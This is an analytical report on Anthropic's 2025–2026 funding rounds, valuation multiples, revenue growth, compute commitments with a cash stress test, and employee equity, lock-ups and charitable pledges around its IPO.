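In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion by selling about 6.7% of the company. In March 2025, investors had valued it at $58 billion before their investment. Raising $65 billion at that price would have brought the valuation to $123 billion and given the new investors 53% of the company. Raising the same sum would have required selling 28% at the September 2025 price and 16% at the February 2026 price.

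Anthropic used its higher valuation to raise more money rather than to sell a smaller stake. In each of its last four rounds, Series E to H, it sold between 5.7% and 7.9% of the company, while the amount raised per round grew almost nineteenfold. A shareholder who owned 10% just before Series E and neither bought nor sold shares would have owned about 7.5% after Series H, counting only the shares sold in those rounds.

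Total dilution was much greater than that. If Anthropic split its shares ten for one, FTX's early-2024 stake of 7.84% would have shrunk to about 2.5% by the IPO. Shares issued in between would then have made up roughly two-thirds of the company. Sales in Series E to H, the IPO and the suppliers' purchase alongside it account for only about 30%. Convertible notes and staff shares probably explain most of the rest.

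The shares Anthropic sold for $3.5 billion in Series E were worth up to $44 billion at the Series H price, so in hindsight its earlier owners gave up a great deal for that cash. But Anthropic was losing money in 2025 and could hardly have waited. It raised most of its outside money later, when it needed the money less urgently and could sell shares at a higher price.

All four lead investors in Series H had bought shares in Series G, and both leads of Series G had bought shares in Series F. Existing owners have less reason than newcomers to bargain hard over the price. A fund that owns 2% of a company and buys 2% of a new round still owns 2% afterward, whatever the price, and a high price helps it report a gain on its older shares. These funds may not have bought in that proportion, though, and overpaying for a larger stake would have cost them money. Buyers in the IPO later valued the company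 at more than the Series H investors had, which is better evidence that the Series H price was not inflated.

### Price against revenue

Anthropic's valuation was about 37 times the run-rate revenue it stated at the time of Series F, 27 times at Series G and 20.5 times at Series H. The multiple fell because the run rate rose more than ninefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while the valuation rose a little over fivefold.

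The multiple had probably been falling for longer. Anthropic later said its run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and the Series E valuation was roughly 60 times that. Sales were growing quickly, so the multiple would have been lower by the March announcement.

Anthropic's actual sales support its May 2026 run rate of $47 billion, though run rates can mislead. That run rate equals about $3.9 billion a month, and second-quarter sales of about $11.6 billion averaged about the same.

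The price was far higher relative to sales already made. Series H valued Anthropic at more than 100 times the roughly $9.3 billion it took in over the fifteen months to the end of March 2026. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) distinguishes pricing a company, using measures such as run rates, from valuing it by estimating its future revenue, profits, investment and risk. He had predicted that investors would price Anthropic. A falling multiple means that the shares had become cheaper relative to sales, but they could still have been expensive relative to an estimate of the company's value.

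The ratio of valuation to revenue stopped falling with the IPO. Third-quarter sales of $17 billion amount to $68 billion a year, and the $1.5 trillion valuation was about 22 times that. Between May and November, the valuation rose slightly faster than revenue.

### Coding tools and business customers

Anthropic's run rate rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August, about $9 billion at the end of the year and $14 billion in February 2026. It had passed $30 billion by April 6, according to AllMind, so it more than doubled in under eight weeks.

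Software developers drove much of this. Anthropic had just launched Claude Code when it announced Series E, and it named Cursor and Codeium, two start-ups that sell coding tools, among its customers (Anthropic, 2025). It made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. The product's run-rate revenue was over $500 million by September and over $2.5 billion by February 2026. By then, businesses accounted for more than half of that revenue, according to the Series G announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

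PitchBook bases its case for Anthropic mainly on Claude Code. The product made up only about 10% of Anthropic's run rate in September 2025 and 18% in February 2026, but these figures leave out coding tools that other companies build on Claude. Coding's total share was therefore larger, though it is unclear by how much.

PitchBook also gives Anthropic 54% of the enterprise coding market. According to AllMind, a November 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of 495 American business decision-makers found the same figure and put Anthropic's share of all business spending on language models at 40%, up from 12% in 2023. Menlo had led Anthropic's Series D and had an interest in a flattering result, which is reason for some caution about these market-share figures.

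The customer numbers also come from Anthropic, but they are consistent with one another. In February 2026, more than 500 customers were each spending over $1 million a year, compared with a dozen two years earlier. Damodaran reports that there were 1,900 by the October filing. Mawson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $2tn IPO bet divides analysts* that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spent at least $100,000 in the year to September. Anthropic's IPO page states that third-quarter revenue and the number of customers at that level both grew more than twelvefold in a year. This suggests that growth came largely from adding big customers, and less from selling more to each one.

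Growth also came from outside coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* attributes some of it to Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds security flaws in software. Anthropic had also launched Cowork, which applies Claude Code's approach to other office work, in January 2026.

Staying at the frontier probably helped to sell all this. In *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side* (Shao, 2026), Campbell Hutcheson of Epoch AI says that revenue often takes off only after a product reaches some threshold of ability, as happened with ChatGPT and Claude Code. It can therefore be rational to pay a premium for computing to get there first. This commercial argument for frontier capital is better supported than the safety argument, because the sales are observable.

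The same customers could also leave. PitchBook expects a lead on benchmarks to have a half-life of 6 to 12 months, but argues that switching costs last longer because companies build Claude Code deep into their systems. The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is some evidence against this. Damodaran attributes it partly to OpenAI's market share gains and to businesses moving to cheaper open models, though Anthropic was also short of computing capacity. He also notes that five customers supplied 25% of Anthropic's revenue. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had warned that a focus on businesses could become a "double-edged sword" if companies cut their AI spending.

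### What a Series H investor had to expect

An investor who bought $100 million of Anthropic shares in May 2026 could sell them for $200 million only if the company were worth $1.93 trillion, assuming it issued no new shares. If the next buyers also paid 20.5 times run-rate revenue, Anthropic would need a run rate of $94 billion, twice what it had in May.

That assumption was optimistic, because the multiple had fallen by about a quarter from Series F to Series G and again from Series G to Series H. If it fell by another quarter, to 15.4, the run rate would have to reach $125 billion. If Anthropic also sold another 7% of itself, then for each share to double, the company would have to be worth nearly $2.1 trillion and the run rate would have to reach about $135 billion.

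Each higher valuation takes more new revenue to double. If the company's valuation stayed at the same multiple of revenue, Anthropic had to add $5 billion of yearly revenue to double a Series F investor's money, $14 billion for a Series G investor and $47 billion for a Series H investor. Someone who bought the Series H investor's shares at a $1.93 trillion valuation would need Anthropic to add another $94 billion to double their own money.

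This looked plausible in the summer of 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* that investors expected a run rate of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year. Third-quarter sales ran at $68 billion a year, and another quarter of 47% growth would bring that to $100 billion. The IPO had already taken Series H investors part of the way. Excluding the new money, the $1.5 trillion valuation meant their shares had gained at most about 45% in less than six months.

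Investors who plan to hold the shares permanently have to care about profits, and the numbers they need are much larger. Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, told Shao that a valuation above $1.4 trillion requires a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit. At the same ratio, a $1.93 trillion valuation requires about $138 billion. To earn that with an after-tax profit margin of 30%, twice its adjusted operating margin in the third quarter, Anthropic would need $460 billion in annual revenue. Its revenue over the previous four quarters was $35.3 billion.

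The gap between $94 billion and $460 billion shows how much the Series H investor's return depends on the next buyer's optimism. Good results may not sustain that optimism. AllMind cites Palantir, a data-analysis company with a very high multiple, whose shares fell 11% in a day in February 2026 after it reported 70% growth.

Anthropic must pay suppliers for the computing capacity it has reserved, but it has no such obligation to deliver this growth to shareholders. If the growth doesn't come, raising capital will become expensive again. If Anthropic's valuation before new investment fell by half, from $900 billion to $450 billion, it would have to sell 12.6% of itself to raise $65 billion. A fall in sales could well cause that drop.

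### What Anthropic said the money was for

Anthropic named safety research as a purpose in four of its five announcements for Series C, E, F, G and H. It also named compute or infrastructure in four of the five.

Anthropic's plans for the Series C money included safety research, products and business customers. For Series E, it put new AI systems and computing capacity first, then interpretability and alignment research, then international expansion. For Series F, it listed capacity to meet business demand, then deeper safety research, then international expansion. By contrast, it did not name safety research among its plans for the $30 billion Series G, which were "frontier research, product development, and infrastructure expansions". The only mention of safety in that announcement came from an executive at GIC, Singapore's state investment fund, who praised the company's standard for "safety,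 performance, and scale".

Anthropic (2026) listed safety and interpretability research first among the uses of its Series H funding, followed by computing to meet growing demand and the expansion of its products and partnerships. In the same announcement, its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, instead listed serving demand, staying "at the research frontier" and bringing Claude to more workplaces.

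Anthropic did not say in these announcements how much money would go to each purpose, so the order of a list is weak evidence of its priorities. A dollar raised for safety research can also free another for data centers. The lists show that Anthropic kept telling investors their money would support safety research, even as the rounds grew to more than a hundred times the size of Series C. In the Series F announcement, it also presented that research as a commercial strength that underpins the performance and reliability of its models.

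The investors' own statements changed more. In 2023, Yasmin Razavi, the Spark Capital partner who joined Anthropic's board with Series C, praised a team "dedicated to building safe and capable AI systems". In May 2026, representatives of the four lead investors in Series H talked about adoption, commercial momentum and how businesses operate, and none mentioned safety.

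## What Anthropic has promised to pay for computing

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had promised its suppliers $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the figure from the last large amendment to the IPO filing. The total equals more than 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace.

### The main contracts

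Most of the terms below come from Zinner and Sean, who went through the filings contract by contract. The amounts for Google and Microsoft are newer and come from 东方财富网's *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the November 10 amendment.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Must Anthropic pay for unused capacity? | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least $121.6 billion | July 2033 | yes | serious breach by Google |
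| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | yes | serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $49.2 billion | mid-2033 | yes | serious breach by Microsoft; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered parts |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | until someone cancels | 90 days' notice from either side, after early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | six-year term | n/a | may not go ahead without financing |
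| Lambda | $34.9 billion | n/a | n/a | Anthropic can cancel because Lambda is late |
| Chip leases | $125.2 billion before interest | five-year term | yes | n/a |
| Google TPU chips (planned) | $125 billion to $150 billion | delivery from 2028 to 2031 | depends on delivery and deployment | n/a |

The first three amounts are minimum spending commitments. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's cloud by July 2033, it would still have to pay the other $21.6 billion, subject to some exceptions. The minimums also rose during the share sale. Google's rose from about $114.5 billion in the October filing to $121.3 billion a week later, and Microsoft's rose from $44.9 billion to $49.2 billion in November.

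Anthropic rents data centers full of Nvidia chips from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Cape Fear Advisors report in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that SpaceX's prospectus listed a fee of $1.25 billion a month. With further deals included, Zinner expects the fee to reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute spending at the third quarter's rate. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave with three months' notice, so Anthropic could lose a large block of capacity that quickly.

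Nscale and Lambda are much smaller cloud companies. Nscale, based in London, would provide the capacity at a campus in West Virginia, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*. Lambda's would come from a Texas data center that Hut 8, a former cryptocurrency miner, is developing, according to CNA's *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026).

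The Lambda and Nscale deals both look uncertain. 金融界's *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026) reports that Lambda did not complete its data center by the agreed date, which gave Anthropic the right to cancel. Anthropic says it does not currently intend to. The analyst Nick Patience wrote on the day trading began that the Nscale contract depends on financing that nobody had yet found. He also wrote that Nvidia, which has helped such companies grow, now promises only "disciplined and selective" support. If either supplier fails, Anthropic will owe less but will also have less computing capacity to run Claude.

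The chip leases are part of a newer approach that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic hopes the approach will make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it.

### Why the published totals differ

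Reports since September have put Anthropic's commitments between $475 billion and $900.9 billion. Kahn gives the lowest figure, which covers only cloud purchases from the main partners. The three big clouds and SpaceXAI account for $389.9 billion of it, on the October figures, and Nscale and Lambda for most of the rest. Kahn also gives a total of up to $750 billion that includes leased chips. He may have reached it by adding the $125.2 billion of chip leases and the top estimate of $150 billion for future TPU chips to the $475 billion, which gives $750.2 billion.

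Two other totals fall in between. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a Reuters story based on the confidential draft, gives a total of at least $518 billion over a decade across six partners. Forlini adds $417 billion of signed contracts to the planned TPU purchases and gets $542 billion to $567 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments were only $54.6 billion at the end of 2025, so Forlini can't be right to date the $417 billion to then.

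The November totals are the broadest, covering purchase commitments and leases of every kind, including those signed after September 30. They are also the latest, which matters because Anthropic was signing contracts very quickly. In the first half of 2026, its purchase commitments rose to $265.6 billion, and its leases that had not yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321.4 billion. It added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June. These categories overlap, so adding them together would count some obligations more than once.

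Anthropic could end up paying more or less than $900.9 billion. Its table of obligations leaves out the planned TPU purchases, which would bring the total above $1 trillion. But Patience lists the SpaceX contract among the largest in the total, and Anthropic could avoid much of that spending by canceling.

### When the bills fall due

Anthropic has to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. The remaining $380.9 billion is due over the following 39 months. That averages about $117 billion a year, three times the third quarter's annualized pace of about $39 billion.

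Almost all of the remaining $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045. If Anthropic spreads its payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft evenly, they will receive only about $120 billion of it. Most of the rest must be for leases and power.

The power contracts are the longest. Global Data Center Hub reports that some have initial terms of 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Several planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, whatever its price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center operator's electricity purchases and promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. Its leases on Broadcom's equipment run for five years, so Anthropic will still be paying for some of these power plants after it has replaced the chips several times.

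Committing to buildings first makes sense because a data center takes longer to arrange than the chips inside it, and Anthropic can use chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. It can reserve the building now and choose the chips once it knows which are best. But a building leased for 20 years is only useful if Anthropic still needs it, which is much harder to predict than which chip will be fastest in 2028.

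### Who pays if Anthropic does not

Anthropic bought only $482 million of property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Other companies pay for the buildings and machines it uses, often with borrowed money, and lenders make these loans partly because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of such debt.

The larger part pays for chips. A company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Investors led by funds of the investment firm Apollo release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, and are repaid from Anthropic's rent.

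If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the machines sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the senior lenders, who provide $30 billion, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders, who provide the other $4.5 billion, are paid last and have no guarantee. If Anthropic defaulted with the whole debt outstanding and the machines sold for $15 billion, the senior lenders would receive all of it, Broadcom would pay them another $15 billion, and the junior lenders would lose everything.

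Most of the senior debt pays 5.75% interest and the junior debt pays 8.5%. The junior debt pays more partly because its lenders rely on Anthropic without Broadcom's help, and partly because they are repaid last.

Broadcom is also exposed because it agreed to accept up to $42 billion of rent in notes. Rijo reports that the usual 9% interest rises to 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period". Anthropic would therefore borrow at a higher rate when it was already in trouble.

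The smaller part of the debt, $15.2 billion, pays for five data centers. Developers build them and rent them to Fluidstack, a data center operator, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might stop paying the developers. Google protects the lenders against part of that loss. At Lake Mariner, one of the five sites, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes toward the debt.

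Google and Broadcom are well placed to give such guarantees, because Google can use spare data centers itself and both companies know others who want TPU chips. The guarantees protect lenders but do little for Anthropic, which would lose the machines along with the lease. And $50 billion is only about 6% of what Anthropic has promised to pay. Without a guarantee, the supplier takes the loss. As Zinner points out, a minimum commitment entitles a supplier to payment but doesn't ensure that Anthropic will have the money.

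### Forecasting demand

At the DealBook Summit in New York in December 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it reserved too little computing, but that if it reserved too much, revenue may not cover the bills and the company could go bankrupt.

EconoTimes reports that Amodei's solution was to plan around a lower-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means ordering only the capacity Anthropic could afford at a growth rate it has about a 90% chance of exceeding. If demand turns out higher, Anthropic loses some sales. Amodei prefers that risk because a company can recover from lost sales more easily than from bankruptcy.

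The expensive short-notice purchases of the third quarter of 2026 suggest that Anthropic did order cautiously in 2025. Customers noticed the shortage too. Patience cites a November survey by the research firm Futurum in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini.

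It is harder to tell whether the 2026 contracts are as cautious, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the 10th percentile of the company's own forecast, and forecasters often underestimate how bad the bad cases could be. Amodei has also said that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth a year. That can hardly be the 10th percentile, so he was probably describing the growth the company expected, with the contracts sized for less.

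If Anthropic made a new bet with this 10% risk every year, and the results were independent, its chance of falling below the line at least once in five years would be about 41%. One such year would not necessarily bankrupt the company, because it has savings. But the contracts last many years, so the growth rate has to hold up for much longer than the next year or two.

### Customers who can leave

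Anthropic's customers have made few comparable promises. About $13.1 billion of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or 80%, came from businesses that pay based on usage. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic is trying to get businesses to commit to future spending by offering lower prices to those that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum. In June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Even if all of it arrived within a year, it would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion due to suppliers.

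Customers' freedom to change how much they use has so far worked in Anthropic's favor. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% in September, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Many of Anthropic's largest accounts must therefore have started much smaller. A company that had signed a three-year contract in 2025 might have committed to far less than it spends now. But customers who can increase their use this quickly without a new contract can also reduce it just as quickly.

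Revenue can also fall even if no customers leave. If competition forced Anthropic to halve its prices while customers used Claude as much as before, usage-based revenue would fall by half and Anthropic would still need the same computers. A long customer contract protects against this only if it fixes the price as well as the amount. The company warns in the S-1 that it may have to reduce prices.

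### A stress test

The following test covers the 12 months from October 2026. It assumes that revenue changes immediately from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year and stays at the new level. Anthropic starts with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, pays the $70.7 billion due, and spends $19 billion on other cash costs, which continue at the third quarter's pace.

| $ billion | Revenue halves | Revenue stays flat | Revenue doubles |
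|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 34 | 68 | 136 |
| Payments due under contracts | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other cash costs | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Cash gained or lost | −56 | −22 | +46 |
| Cash left from the $131.9 billion | 76 | 110 | 178 |
| Cash left including November's share sales | 182 | 216 | 284 |

The last row adds about $105 billion from the IPO and the suppliers' purchase alongside it. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused credit.

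Anthropic survives the year easily in all three cases, even without the November money. Halving is a severe but conceivable case, and would bring revenue down to $8.5 billion a quarter, a level Anthropic first passed only in the spring of 2026. Revenue could fall that far if a rival released a better model, a price war broke out, or Anthropic withheld a model it thought unsafe.

The doubling case is slightly too generous because other costs would rise with sales, but it is realistic about computing. The payments due are about 1.8 times the third quarter's annualized pace, and a dollar buys more capacity under long contracts than under short-term ones, so Anthropic could probably serve twice as much business with the computing it has already ordered.

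The payments become harder to meet in October 2027, when the average bill rises to $117 billion a year. If revenue had halved and never recovered, Anthropic would lose about $102 billion a year and run out of money in the summer of 2029. If revenue stayed at $68 billion, it would lose $68 billion a year and run out at about the end of 2030. Both estimates ignore taxes, interest and new funding. They also assume that Anthropic would pay for everything it had ordered, although it could avoid some of that spending.

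### How fast revenue has to grow

Anthropic says in the S-1 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Based on the figures above, it needs revenue to average roughly $136 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030 to cover $117 billion a year for computing and $19 billion for everything else without using its savings. That is twice the third quarter's pace and requires growth of roughly 30% a year.

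Sales growth of 30% a year is fast for a company this large, but it would be a sharp slowdown for Anthropic, whose sales rose by 47% in the third quarter alone. Shareholders need much faster growth than 30%, so Anthropic could pay every supplier on time and still be a terrible investment at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic could cancel some of its contracts if growth fell short. Those with SpaceXAI, Lambda and Nscale make up about $200 billion of the total. Anthropic can leave the first two, and the third may never start. Tully's estimate that Anthropic can cancel 30% of its seven largest contracts implies a similar figure, $189 billion. Leaving SpaceXAI would help most, as it could save up to $37 billion a year until 2029, more than a third of the yearly loss in the worst case. The other exits depend on a supplier's failure and may not be available when Anthropic needs them. Anthropic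 has no right to leave Google, Amazon or Microsoft just because it has lost customers.

Resale is a weaker protection. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, rivals would probably want its chips and data centers, and suppliers might agree to release it from some contracts. But if businesses everywhere were spending less on AI, few buyers would offer a good price. Investors would also be most reluctant to provide more money in a general downturn.

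Anthropic's savings are its best protection, and they put it in a better position in November 2026 than the S-1's warning suggests. It could survive a bad year, and probably two, without anyone's permission, but not while expanding as it has. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the annual bill would pass $117 billion before the end of 2027, and Anthropic would need to sign many more contracts like these to stay at the frontier.

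## Staff shares, share sales and pledges to give

Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, which reduces the cash it has to raise from investors and gives employees who expect the price to rise a reason to stay. The company's results for the third quarter of 2026 imply that this pay cost roughly $1 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts the staff at 5,300, which makes the average about $200,000 per employee for the quarter. Companies generally fix this cost when they grant the shares, so these figures exclude whatever employees gained as the price rose.

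Some of this pay comes as options and restricted stock units. A restricted stock unit is a promise of one share if the employee stays until a set date. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share price falls from $80 to $40, a stock unit loses half its value, an option to buy at $10 falls in value from $70 to $30, and an option to buy at $60 becomes worthless. Early employees' options have low purchase prices, so they can keep some value in a crash that makes a recent recruit's options worthless.

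### Selling before the IPO

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so Anthropic arranged tender offers, in which staff could sell theirs at a set price. The first was in the spring of 2025, according to McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. The 2025 terms below come from The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The 2026 terms come from Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

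| | Spring 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Anthropic | outside investors |
| Company valuation | $61.5 billion | at least $350 billion |
| Who could sell | current and former staff with two years' service | current and former staff with one year's service |
| Limit per person | 20% of their shares, up to $2 million | n/a |
| Planned size | several hundred million dollars | $5 billion to $6 billion |

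All of these reports describe plans, so staff may have sold less.

Anthropic used its own cash for the 2025 offer. The company was losing money and had raised $3.5 billion in March, so investors in effect paid for the offer. It came to several hundred million dollars, about a tenth of that round or more, and Anthropic had not listed buying employees' shares among the round's purposes. The 2026 offer was much larger but cost the company nothing, because outside investors bought the shares.

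Anthropic's valuation was 24 times higher at the IPO than when employees sold shares in 2025, so $2 million of those shares could have become as much as $49 million. The real figure is probably a good deal lower, because Anthropic issued many new shares in between. But employees could not have known this in 2025, and someone whose salary and savings both depend on one start-up has good reason to sell some shares.

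The IPO gave some shareholders another chance to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* described a plan to let them sell in the offering. Anthropic also considered unusually long limits on later sales. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million shares in the offering, worth $2 billion.

### When staff can sell after the IPO

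Companies usually make insiders agree to a lock-up, a period after the IPO in which they can't sell, so that heavy selling doesn't push the price down. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. From the first day of trading, directors and officers other than the founders, and current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 315 million shares between them, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the group could sell no more than 10% of its locked-up securities then.

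If 315 million is that 10%, the group holds about 3.15 billion shares, options and stock units. At the IPO price of $83 they would be worth about $260 billion, or 17% of the company, before subtracting what option holders must pay to exercise them. That is nearly twice what the seven founders own. The part available on the first day was worth $26 billion, more than four times the largest estimate for the February tender offer. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of it the holders sold, as MarketWatch points out.

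Most other shares stay locked for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though the lock-up could end sooner after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders have to wait up to 365 days, though some of their shares may be released after about 180. These terms come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The lock-up also delays donations, because many employees can't give away most of their shares before the spring.

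Waiting to sell is risky for employees because other holders may sell before most of them can. Between December 15 and February 2, other blocks totaling about 1.3 billion shares leave the lock-up, and another 1.7 billion follow soon after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. In *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*, Pau gives the example of the chipmaker Cerebras, whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its IPO, hurting employees who had kept theirs.

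### How Anthropic matches donated shares

Anthropic adds its own shares to those that employees give to charity. In its 2022 job advertisements, it offered three shares for each one donated, on up to half of an employee's equity. By 2025 the offer to new recruits had fallen to one for one, on up to a quarter. Employees who had joined on the earlier terms reportedly kept them, and the plan documents Anthropic filed with its S-1 still contain both rates. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part.

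TechCrunch estimated on the first day of trading, with the shares at about $95, that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add roughly $53 billion. These figures imply that about $15 billion of the pledges, or about two-thirds, came from people on the older three-for-one terms, and that $8 billion qualified for the lower rate. Although pledging is common at Anthropic, the $23 billion is only about 8% of what non-founder staff, directors and consultants appear to hold.

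The match dilutes the other shareholders. Weinberg drew attention to this in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* when Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for the match. By TechCrunch's figures, the match comes to about 560 million shares, or just over 3% of the company.

In October Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, into its new Public Benefit Fund. Together, the fund and the match account for more than 8% of Anthropic, a larger stake than it sold to raise $65 billion in its Series H. A company desperate for capital would be unlikely to give away so much stock that it could have sold. Anthropic could answer that the match helped it hire people who might otherwise have worked elsewhere or outside AI, and that it agreed to the most generous terms when the shares were worth very little.

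### How pledged shares become money for charities

Staff can give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that exists to manage other people's donations. Pollard names Daffy as one provider that works with Anthropic. The employee transfers shares to the provider, which becomes their legal owner. In the US, the employee can usually claim a tax deduction at once and avoids tax on the shares' rise in value. Anthropic adds its matching shares, which are non-voting Class N shares. The provider can sell the shares once the lock-up allows, and the employee then recommends grants to charities.

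US law sets no deadline for grants from a donor-advised fund, whereas a private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. An employee can therefore have given away millions of dollars, none of which has reached a working charity.

Before the IPO, the shares were hard to sell. In 2025 Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested a way around this. In its example, an employee called Alice wants to give $100,000 to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. She contributes $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic's three-for-one match brings the total to $100,000. An outside donor then gives MATS cash immediately and takes over the financial interest in those shares. From then on, the outside donor's charitable money gains or loses value with Anthropic.

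### What a pledge does to an early employee's $10 million

Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares, gives half to a donor-advised fund, and gets the three-for-one match. The share price then halves. Leaving taxes aside, the result depends on whether the fund had already sold its shares.

| | Employee holds | Charitable account holds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | $10 million | nothing |
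| After the gift and match | $5 million | $20 million |
| Price halves, account still holds shares | $2.5 million | $10 million |
| Price halves, account had already sold | $2.5 million | $20 million |

Without the gift, the employee would have had $5 million after the price fell. So the gift costs the employee $2.5 million at the lower price and leaves charities with at least $10 million. A newer employee on the one-for-one terms could have given only $2.5 million. After the fall, that employee would hold $3.75 million, and the account would hold $2.5 million if it had kept its shares.

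Before the gift, a 10% rise in the share price was worth $1 million to the employee. Afterward, it is worth $500,000 to the employee and $2 million to the causes in the account. An employee who cares only about personal wealth now has less reason to want the price to rise, but one who cares equally about those causes has more, because $25 million now depends on the price instead of $10 million.

### The founders' 80%

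The largest pledge comes from the seven founders, each of whom has promised to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to philanthropy, according to the S-1. Amodei set out the pledge in his January 2026 essay, where he wrote that the danger was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders own about 1.69 billion shares in total. 80% of those shares were worth about $79 billion at the Series H price and $112 billion at the IPO price. If the founders keep the pledge in full, they will still have about $4 billion each on average at the IPO price. They can also keep their special voting share, since a founder needs only 2% of the voting shares they held at the IPO to keep helping control it.

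The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom, and Anthropic describes the pledges in the S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders could give to working charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. A founder could therefore fulfill the pledge by moving shares into a foundation he or she runs, and working charities might not receive most of the money for decades.

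### Which promises are binding

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | not legally binding |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | shares already set aside, but Anthropic owns the fund |
| Company match | $46 billion | set out in the filed plan documents |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | final once the shares are in a donor-advised fund |

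These promises add up to about $248 billion, and the founders can withdraw nearly half of that. Anthropic has not published a timetable for spending from the Public Benefit Fund, so the public cannot make it spend by any particular date either. Its board may add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reports is the IPO price. The first threshold would be about $124.50 a share.

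The staff gifts are the firmest of these commitments because an employee who has transferred shares to a donor-advised fund can't take them back, even if the share price or their opinion of Anthropic changes. Before the transfer, how binding a pledge is depends on the plan's terms.

The founders may be slow to give even if they are sincere. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects the sense of peril around AI to make its donors give more urgently. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls discussing which charities do the most good with Amodei when both were doctoral students. This long-standing interest makes it more likely that they mean the pledge, but they have also been busy running Anthropic.

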